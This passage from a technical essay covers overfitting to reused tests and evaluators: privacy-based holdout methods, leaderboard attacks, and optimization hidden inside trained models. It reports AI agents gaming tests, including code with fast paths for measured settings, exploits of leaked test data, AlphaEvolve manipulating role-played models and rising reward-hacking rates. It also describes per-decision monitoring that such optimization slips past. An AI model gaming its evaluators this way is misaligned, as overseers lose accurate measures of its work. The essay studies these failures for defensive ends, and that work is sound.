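Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked the attributes most strongly correlated with the label in the training set. She then dropped any whose correlation in the holdout set was weak or had the opposite sign, and classified records by a vote of the rest. When she selected 500 attributes, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets. In effect,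 she had unintentionally carried out Blum and Hardt's attack, with attributes in place of random guesses.

With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy, though it could be off by up to 4 percentage points because the threshold was 0.04. When 20 of the attributes did have a weak link to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The experiment used Gaussian noise instead of the Laplace noise in the theorem, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test the exact guarantee.

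A strong optimizer could exhaust the budget quickly because it tends to produce candidates that overfit the training data. *The Generic Holdout*, by Nakkiran and Błasiok, proposes reporting only whether a candidate passes, and stopping after a few passes. Until something passes, every answer is "fail", so the optimizer could have produced the same sequence of attempts without access to the holdout set. The usual bounds for questions fixed in advance therefore apply. With 4,000 test days and a pass mark of 55%, a list of random guesses passes with a probability of at most two in a billion. Even after a million such attempts, the chance of a false pass is at most 0.2%. However, the optimizer gets almost no guidance from the holdout set.

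### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, gives somewhat more feedback. It publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a step η, only if the score beats the previous best by at least η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

The proof works by counting the possible histories. Scores between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times, so about (1/η)·log(k/η) bits are enough to record when each improvement happened and what the new score was. A bound that holds for every possible history at once therefore covers any adaptive strategy. A smaller η gives finer scores but allows more histories. The best choice of η gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for an ordinary leaderboard under attack.

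Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically, requiring an improvement of at least one standard error. Even when they adapted the attack to use only the lists that improved on the previous best, the reported score rose no more than expected for the best of k random lists. The mechanism did little harm in ordinary use, since replaying 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition gave nearly the same rankings.

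The guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 4,000 records and 1,000 submissions, the error bound is about 0.16, ignoring its constant factor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that an error of 0.01 needs about a million records. It also notes that someone who opens a new account for every submission gets a score each time, so the original attack works again. Another attack, in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), needs only the published improvements. It tracks which attribute caused the latest jump in score and builds a model from attributes chosen this way.

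### The exponential mechanism

Instead of adding noise to scores, one can randomize the choice itself. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar developed the exponential mechanism for this in 2007. If s(a) is option a's average score over n records, each between 0 and 1, and D is a base distribution that doesn't depend on the data, the mechanism picks a with probability proportional to

D(a) × exp(ε·n·s(a)/2).

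Replacing one record changes each s(a) by at most 1/n, which changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so no option's probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε.

The best policy under a KL penalty has this same formula, with β = εn/2. That policy is therefore private with respect to the records behind its scores, with ε = 2β/n.

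Privacy still allows very strong optimization. With 4,000 records and ε = 0.1, β is 200. Among 1,000 equally likely options, the chosen one has at least a 95% chance of scoring within 0.05 of the best. The operators would need a β of about 2.8 or less, or an ε of about 0.0014 or less, to guarantee that no option becomes more than 16 times as likely as under the base distribution, whatever the scores.

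### Limits on the number of queries

A dataset of n records can support accurate answers to exponentially many questions if the analyst fixes them all in advance. If the questions are adaptive, meaning each can depend on earlier answers, efficient methods based on privacy can answer about n², and they can't do much better in the worst case. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions.

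The attack reconstructs the hidden data one record at a time. In each round, the analyst asks roughly n² questions built from a fingerprinting code, a tool that uses the marks in a pirated film to trace the customers who leaked it. Accurate answers must depend on the hidden records, so they reveal one of them, which the analyst leaves out of the next round. Encryption prevents the answering program from working out how the questions apply to records it doesn't hold. After about n rounds, the analyst knows nearly the whole dataset and can easily find a question on which the dataset is misleading.

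*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduces the number of questions the attack needs to about n², using a code that adapts as it identifies records. That is close to the number that privacy methods can answer accurately. The paper also proves that when each record has about n² attributes, even unlimited computing power doesn't prevent the attack.

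These results assume that the analyst knows the distribution the data came from and that records have many attributes. If only a few kinds of record are possible, a moderate sample reveals the whole distribution, and overfitting is not a problem.

The Ladder avoids this limit because it reports only the best score so far. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this advantage can disappear when a test measures several things. Suppose three grid plans have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on cost and reliability, where lower is better. The second plan beats the first if the two criteria count equally, and the third beats both if only reliability matters. Each plan sets a record under some weighting, so an accurate leaderboard has to release new information for each one.

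The number of possible records of this kind grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the test set still needs to grow only as log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, the test set has to grow as √k, which is the same quadratic limit that applies to general adaptive queries. Naming only the winner under each weighting doesn't avoid this limit.

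Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They submitted thousands of random "routers", which choose one of two models to answer each prompt, and combined the successful ones by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard revealed a router's scores on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The other revealed only new records for the overall score. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

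| Benchmark | Scores on several criteria | Overall records only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. Requiring improvements of more than half a percentage point reduced the false wins on HELM Capabilities to 66.8% and 8.4%. These were deliberate attacks, and the next section takes up the empirical question of how often ordinary development has a similar effect. But for the grid planner, a simulator that reports cost, reliability and equipment wear separately reveals more than one that reports only a combined score.

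### Noise inside the model

Noise can also go into the simulated world instead of the answers. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player tries to survive monsters' fireballs. The network learned from 10,000 games played at random. They then trained an agent entirely inside this simulation and tested it in the real game. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

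In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could see the simulation's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

The network predicts a range of possible next moments and picks one at random. A temperature setting controls how random the pick is. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes this setting as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. The table gives average scores with standard deviations, and the real scores come from 100 games at each temperature.

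| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful despite near-perfect simulated scores. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the simulation. Any further randomness made the simulation too hard to learn from, although the resulting agent was more consistent.

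There is no theorem about how many queries are safe with this kind of noise. Choosing the temperature also requires testing in the real game, because the simulated score only fell as the temperature rose and did not show where the real score would peak.

The improvement also depended on what the network had already learned. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never shot fireballs because the simulation could not switch to the outcomes in which they do. Raising the temperature restored those outcomes. It would not help a grid simulator that has no representation of cascading failures, because added randomness cannot produce an event to which the model assigns zero probability.

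### Errors that noise cannot hide

Privacy noise has a similar limitation. It keeps a plan's average score on the test data close to the average it would get on unlimited data of the same kind, but both averages use the same scoring rule. If the simulator ignores cascading failures, a flawed plan gets a high score on all 4,000 recorded days and would get one on any other 4,000. No single record causes the error, so limiting each record's influence doesn't reduce it. In the robot navigation task where recorded positions changed by only half the true distance, a holdout set from the same recordings would have contained the same mistake.

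More data reduces the incidental protection from noise, because the noise needed for a given ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the systematic error stays the same size. At ε = 0.1, the noise scale falls from 0.0025 with 4,000 records to 0.00001 with a million.

Much larger noise would give some protection, but only by making the choice closer to random. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is flawed and scores 6, while the values and errors of sound plans follow the earlier bell curves. Best-of-30 picks a flawed plan about 0.3% of the time and otherwise achieves an average true value of 1.44. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every score cuts the risk to about 0.13%, but also cuts the average true value to 0.62. Searching only 13 plans without noise carries the same risk and achieves an average of 1.18.

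## How badly are reused tests exploited in practice?

Blum and Hardt's attack used 4,000 submissions to raise a useless predictor's score to 71%, and the lower bounds imply that no efficient defence works against every analyst. Machine learning researchers have tuned their models against the same public tests for years, usually with exact scores and no limit on attempts. If this tuning inflated scores as the attack did, much of the reported progress would not be real. The record of human researchers is reassuring, but AI systems that search against a test have exploited it more in some settings.

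### New test sets for old models

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources, copied the original labelling process, and ran old and recent models on both the original and new test sets.

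Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The drop could come from overfitting to the old images or from the new images being harder. To tell which, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the rankings barely changed. Overfitting should have made later models' gains shrink on the new test, because those models come from more rounds of tuning on the old one.

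The difficulty of the test images strongly affected accuracy. When Recht and colleagues chose the ImageNet candidates that human labellers had picked most consistently, models' average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they instead matched the original images' consistency as closely as they could, average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test.

This evidence can't rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount. Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner check, because contestants see their scores on one hidden test set throughout the competition, and Kaggle then uses a second set once to rank them at the end. Both sets come from the same data, so harder examples can't explain a gap in scores between them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar et al., 2019) compared scores on the two sets in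 more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Automated tuning, in which a program searches for a model's best settings, has a more mixed record. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed runs of such programs. In about 60% of the runs, the search never moved to settings that scored better on the validation data but worse on new data. When it did, the loss was usually mild.

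### Why thousands of submissions did so little

Real submissions resemble one another, unlike the unrelated random guesses that the attack submits. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that this similarity limits the harm from reusing a test. Chance affects the gap between two models' scores only through examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On a test of 10,000 images, two unrelated models with 80% accuracy differ in this way on 32% of the images, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.57 points. If they differ on only 4% of the images, the standard deviation is 0.2 points.

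Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that having many categories also makes a reused test harder to exploit, because a wrong guess then reveals little about the right label. Recht and colleagues add that researchers may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder by building only on clear improvements. They also suggest that standard training methods produce a fairly narrow range of models.

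Arora and Zhang's *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) makes the idea of a narrow range measurable. Imagine an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from anyone's use of the test. The shortest instructions that would let this expert rebuild a model limit how much the model can depend on the test. Instructions of k bits can describe at most 2^k models, so the counting argument behind the Ladder applies here too. With 95% confidence, the chosen model's score on n test examples is within

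√((k·ln 2 + ln 40) / (2n))

of its true accuracy. With 10,000 examples and a 100-bit description, this is about 6 points. If the model could depend on everything in a record of 1,000 exact scores, the description would need about 13,300 bits and the bound would be a useless 68 points. Thousands of queries are therefore tolerable if the result is short to describe.

### Can another agent rebuild the result from a short note?

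Human researchers can't forget what they learned from a test, but a fresh copy of an AI agent starts without that knowledge. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used fresh copies to test the explanation on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. An "explorer" agent made up to several hundred attempts at building a model and saw a validation score after each one. A second agent condensed the explorer's strategy into at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a third tried to rebuild the model from that note and the training data. All the agents were copies of Claude Opus.

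The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout. For 38 of 41 new best scores by the explorer, a 32-token note was enough to come within 5% of the score. In one language-modelling run with about 30 non-standard choices, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were not.

The 5% tolerance is too loose to test much on some tasks. On a sentiment task where a similar search reached 94.3%, agents with a blank note averaged 91.1%, so they would also have passed. The notes didn't yield a useful guarantee either, because the bound for a 32-token note is about 20 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples.

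Limiting the explorer's feedback gives a better bound. In another experiment, it learned only whether each model beat the previous best, with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. There are about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement, so 24 bits are enough to record any one of them. With 5,000 examples, the bound is 4.7 points, and a tighter formula for high accuracies lowers it to 2.5 on CIFAR-10. The actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points. On all eight tasks, the explorer did at least as well as it had with exact scores.

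Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples, telling them to maximize the score, and shrinking the validation set on several tasks. The agents trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints their validation result was more than 10% better than their holdout result. Agents working from 128-token notes failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. Rebuilding from a note can therefore detect blatant exploitation, but this experiment didn't test subtler kinds. The bounds also assume that the agent didn't memorize the validation data before the experiment began.

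### Programs that recognize the test

An agent can exploit a test without knowing its answers if its program can recognize the test's conditions. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up graphics-processor programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model saw the best program so far and its speed under several settings, typically three, such as different problem sizes. It then proposed a revision, which replaced the old program if it scored higher. After the last round, Gallego ran the winning program once under a setting that had not been used in the search.

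No prompt asked the models to game the test, and the instructions required programs to work under any setting. Of 53 winners that were at least 5% faster under the measured settings, 16 failed to keep that gain under the new setting. The table shows four of these 16, with speeds relative to the original program.

| Task | Model | Measured settings | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in a cryptographic proof | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1× | 0.90× |
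| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Multiplication in a binary field | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1× | 0.34× |
| Cryptographic table lookup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong results |

In the first case, a parameter d was 2 in every measured setting. By round four, Claude had added a fast path for d = 2 and left a slow one for all other values. The instructions banned fixing such values in advance, so the program read d while running and checked whether it was 2. In the third case, Claude rewrote a shared routine in a way that happened to suit only the measured settings. The rewrite contained no such check, so a reviewer looking for suspicious conditions would have missed it.

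Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to programs tuned to particular settings, two to errors in code that didn't run under the measured settings, and three to general strategies that suited only the measured data. The other two were harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement. The 30% failure rate therefore includes some failures that weren't exploitation. The rate is also imprecise because each model had one run per task on one type of chip. When Gallego repeated three of Claude's runs, one gain disappeared and another program exploited the test differently.

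Three task descriptions had accidentally named the "new" setting, and four winning programs contained code written for it. A follow-up compared runs with and without this information, and hiding it removed all four cases. Three of the four programs were still much faster than the original under the new setting, but the fourth fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times.

Limiting feedback would have given little protection here. Gallego calculates that with three settings and ten rounds, even one bit of feedback per round allows an error larger than the entire range of scores. Keeping the error within a tenth of that range would take about 530 independently drawn settings with one-bit feedback, or 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models received.

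*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploitation of flawed data from exploitation of repeated scoring. It tested seven AI agents on prediction tasks with optional shortcuts. In two tasks, the test contained people or devices from the training data, or near-copies of training examples, so an agent could look up values instead of predicting them. Judges classified 82.5% of runs on one task and 72.5% on the other as exploitation. In the third task, the labels were coin flips, so only overfitting to the public test could beat 50%, and the exploitation rate was 16.3%. That rate isn't due to scores alone, because the agents could also open the file containing the test labels. Warning agents against shortcuts lowered the overall exploitation rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

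### Choosing which model to publish

A developer can also exploit a test by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers from two anonymous models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the highest-rated variant is best-of-27 selection, where the candidates are whole models and the proxy is the rating.

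The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at a company that competes on the leaderboard, report their simulation's results inconsistently. One part of their paper gives an advantage of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the result depends on the assumed spread between variants, and reports negligible differences among 50 identical variants.

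Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, but picking the highest-rated copy can still exploit chance differences. An interval of about ±21 points implies a standard deviation of roughly 11, so the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be overrated by about 21 points on average. Collecting more votes would reduce this error.

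Two versions of a larger model differed by 38 points. If voters preferred one of them, choosing it would also raise the true rating, and any harm would depend on how well votes reflect quality outside the Arena. Singh and colleagues found that votes may reflect that quality poorly. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks.

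The leaderboard, now called Arena, requires developers to confirm that a model scored before release is identical to the one they will release. A developer who tests many variants and releases the best one would still meet that requirement.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 puzzles

The ARC-AGI-1 benchmark tests reasoning with puzzles on coloured grids. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions reused the same 100 private puzzles and gave contestants about 10,000 scores on them. If 10,000 unrelated systems could each solve half of all such puzzles, the luckiest would score about 69% on these 100. Real entries often build on earlier ones, so luck probably had much less effect. However, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that contestants could learn about the hidden puzzles from how changes to their systems affected the scores.

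*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that scores typically fell by 10–20% from public to private puzzles, though only 13 of 66 papers reported both. The private puzzles seem to be harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. The organizers have since adopted a split like Kaggle's, with one set of 120 puzzles for scores during a competition and another 120 for the final result (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

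### When a few queries are enough

The number of queries alone is a poor measure of risk. Suppose an agent writes 50 programs to control a power grid and learns only whether each one sets a new record, which at most seven do. If the operators test on 4,000 independent days, Bertran and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence bound of 5.3 percentage points on the gap between the seventh record and that program's true score. With only three scenarios, the bound is 192 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

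A few queries can therefore do serious harm when a test has only a few fixed conditions that a program can be tuned to, while thousands may do little harm when the test is large, the candidates are similar, and the winning strategy is short to describe. The number of queries can also understate how much search took place, because a language model may consider many programs before it submits one, as the next section discusses.

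Operators can make test conditions harder to recognize by drawing them from a wide range and avoiding obvious values. Two of Gallego's tests caught specialized programs by using grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide, because the programs had fast paths only for powers of two. Unpredictable sizes would not expose a program that relies on a broader pattern, such as demand always being spread evenly across the grid, so operators would also have to vary how demand is spread.

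## Can the source of the candidates hide optimization that a search limit does not count?

A cap on search limits how far the final choice can move from the source of the candidates, so its protection depends on how safe that source is. Suppose the grid operators replace the program that imitates engineers' plans with a new proposer, which its developers trained for months by rewarding plans that the simulator scored highly. This training raised the share of flawed plans from one in 10,000 to one in ten. If the simulator still scores flawed plans above all sound ones, a search of ten candidates picks a flawed plan 65% of the time, compared with 0.1% with the old program. The operators search no harder than before, but most of the optimization happened during training, which the cap does not count.

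### How the ratios multiply

Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted source, P(a) its probability under the new proposer, and Q(a) its probability after selection. Then

Q(a)/D(a) = [Q(a)/P(a)] × [P(a)/D(a)].

Searching n candidates keeps Q/P at or below n but does not affect P/D. In the example, training made flawed plans 1,000 times as likely, so a search of ten candidates allows up to 10,000 times the original risk, which is no limit. Running the proposer's first suggestion without a search would still carry 1,000 times the original risk.

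Training can also lower P/D for the plans that matter. If the developers had trained the proposer on engineers' objections to dangerous plans and cut the share of flawed plans to one in a million, a search over ten plans would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of choosing a flawed one. The problem arises when training exploits the same errors as the later selection.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that deliberately moves search into the proposer, by training a language model until a single answer from it resembles the winner of best-of-n. Choosing the best of ten draws from a perfect copy of best-of-1,000 is equivalent to best-of-10,000, because each draw is already the best of 1,000. If the copy were trained on the original grid source, the risk from ten draws would rise from 0.1% to 63%.

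The process can also be repeated. The model learns to imitate the better of two responses from a reference copy of itself, the copy is updated to match the new model, and training continues. If each round works perfectly, it doubles the effective number of candidates, so 20 rounds are equivalent to picking the best of about a million, although no round compares more than two. In a summarization test, rewards kept rising under the repeated version after single-round versions with 4, 8 and 16 candidates had levelled off. Google DeepMind trained its Gemma 1.1 open models with a practical variant, which uses crude two-sample estimates and updates the reference copy gradually, so the exact doubling is an idealization.

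Adding up the KL divergence of each round would miss most of this. One round of best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, and 20 rounds sum to 3.9, but the final model is 12.9 nats from the original. The logarithms of the ratios add up for any single answer, but KL divergence averages them over the answers a model gives, and later rounds favour answers that earlier rounds had already made more likely.

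### Search without visible steps

Chess shows how much search a network can absorb. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, an engine that searches many moves ahead, to evaluate 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each, or about 8,900 days of work for one processor. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict those evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Almost every game soon leaves the positions in the training data, so the network can't have memorized its moves.

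The table compares it with other systems. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs and are not on the same scale as ratings against people.

| System | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
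| Leela, policy network only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish (the teacher) | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The systems differ in training and design, so only large gaps in their ratings are informative. Still, a network with no search played nearly as well as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Search also added more than 500 rating points to Leela, so a cap on visible search does limit playing strength, but it doesn't limit the ability already in the network.

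A network can also carry out something like a search while it computes a single answer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Leela's policy network on puzzles whose solution includes Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. They replaced the network's internal values for one square with values from a slightly altered position. When Leela's next move would land on that square, the effect in one middle layer was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential square not directly involved, the equivalent drop was only to about 37%. A small classifier could also predict Leela's next move from the internal values with 92% accuracy. In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025)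 found that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies a lot with the position.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports plans inside an agent that was given neither a model of its world nor a planning procedure. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's internal values which squares it would later cross and which way it would push each box. These predictions formed whole routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. Editing the routes inside the agent changed what it did.

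Chess and Sokoban have exact rules, and none of these networks was exploiting a faulty score. But in every case, an operator counting candidates would have seen only one move at a time.

### Finding flaws in few tries

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to revise programs, scores them with an automatic evaluator, and builds the next round from the better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples from the language model, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions. In its usual mode, each program is itself a search that can try millions of mathematical constructions within a time limit of, for example, 100 seconds. A cap of ten programs would therefore allow tens of millions of candidates. A limit on evaluations would count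 these candidates only if the programs couldn't calculate the score themselves.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. For example, an evaluator might check only at selected points that a function is positive, and the function could be negative between them. In another experiment, inexpensive language models played the characters in a logic puzzle. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average out of a possible $110 because the models often failed to follow their roles. Over the next several iterations, AlphaEvolve went from clarifying its wording to manipulating the models into abandoning their roles, and reached the full $110. Georgiev and colleagues don't say how often it exploited loopholes, but these cases show that a weak evaluator can fail within a handful of well-chosen attempts.

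How often a model exploits its evaluator seems to depend heavily on its training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tool-based tasks with opportunities to cheat, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the highest rate was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, while the related DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6%. If V3 were the trusted source, R1-Zero would produce exploits about 23 times as often before any selection. If exploits always scored highest, best-of-10 would pick one about 6% of the time with V3 and 78% with R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as suggestive only, and warns against concluding that larger models generally cheat more.

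More capable models don't necessarily exploit more. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the benchmark's tasks with no exploits. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long projects, stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

A proposer can also learn to predict its evaluator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured whether models could tell what a flawed evaluator would accept. In its training environment, visible reward hacking appeared only in models that had measurably developed this ability. Such a model could, in principle, use its predictions to discard weak candidates before submitting any, and a count of queries to the evaluator would not include this search.

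### When the trusted source is an imitation

In the cases so far, the trusted source was safe and the proposer departed from it. But operators usually have only a model that imitates the engineers, not the engineers' own distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

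Suppose the engineers never switch off a certain safety relay. The imitator's limited data cannot rule this action out, so the imitator gives it a probability of one in 10,000. The imitator is still an excellent model by the usual measure of imitation. A policy that always switches off the relay has a KL divergence of only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the imitator, so a budget of 10 nats would permit it, even though its divergence from the engineers is infinite.

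A cap on the density ratio works better here. With a cap of ten, the policy could switch off the relay at most one time in 1,000. But the operators would have to base that guarantee on how often the imitator does harm, not on how often the engineers do.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every program that could explain the engineers' behaviour, and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then does whatever earns a high score. No amount of past data can distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the imitator must give at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to programs of the second kind. After the event, an optimizer can follow the high-scoring behaviour with a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

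The extra instructions have to describe the goal, the event and a search for high-scoring behaviour. Suppose this takes 100 bits. That is 69 nats in total, however long the behaviour lasts. Spread over 100,000 decisions, it is 0.0007 nats per decision, which would look negligible to anyone who monitors each decision separately.

More data helps very little. As data accumulates, more simple events have already occurred, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For the grid, a new event could be as simple as the first day on which two particular lines fail together.

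The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it, and the idealized imitator cannot be computed. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as the imitator. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The KL budget covered the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply counts as neutral and gets half the maximum reward, and continuing the silence used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

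GPT-3.5 judged the plain imitator's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was as common as before at 10 nats and more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (e^10 is about 22,000) would have such a silent teacher, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the imitator. This is a reasonable guess, but they couldn't measure it. The agent's behaviour was also bad but not dangerous, and it was simple for reasons unrelated to the theorem's claim that near-optimal behaviour tends to be simple.

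Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the engineers and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives zero to switching off the relay, the imitator gives zero too. When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. These requests become rarer over time. As long as the set contains the true model, any policy within a KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the engineers. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a small ensemble where disasters are possible, since all of its members could miss the same possibility.

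### Measuring from the original base

The most direct remedy for a trained proposer is to measure Q/D instead of Q/P. This is often practical with language models, because developers can calculate how likely the same text is under both the trained model and the untuned one.

To enforce a cap of M, they can accept each proposed plan with probability min(1, M × D(a)/P(a)) and otherwise draw again. The proposer described earlier makes flawed plans 1,000 times as likely as the trusted source does. If training raised the probability of every flawed plan by that same factor and left the relative odds of sound plans unchanged, a cap of M = 10 accepts 1% of the flawed plans and all of the sound ones, so about 0.11% of accepted plans are flawed.

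The rule also rejects good plans that training made much more likely. A plan that is 20 nats more likely under the trained model than under its base would pass only about once in 50 million attempts. Developers train a model to make it differ from its base, so a cap measured from the base can remove most of the benefit of training.

Developers often move the reference point instead. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), they usually measure KL divergence from a model that has already been fine-tuned once, and the choice of reference has received too little attention. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, because the penalty otherwise grows until it stops further progress. In *ARMOR* (2026), runs with such resets performed better than runs without them. Each reset returns the measured divergence to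 near zero, but the model remains as far from the original as it was before the reset.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, warns that resets weaken the link to the base model. It describes runs in which reward rose steadily while scores on separate tests fell, typically between steps 100 and 300, and recommends a fixed reference with a stronger penalty or earlier stopping. Developers who use resets to improve training could still record the distance from the original model, as Sessa and colleagues did.

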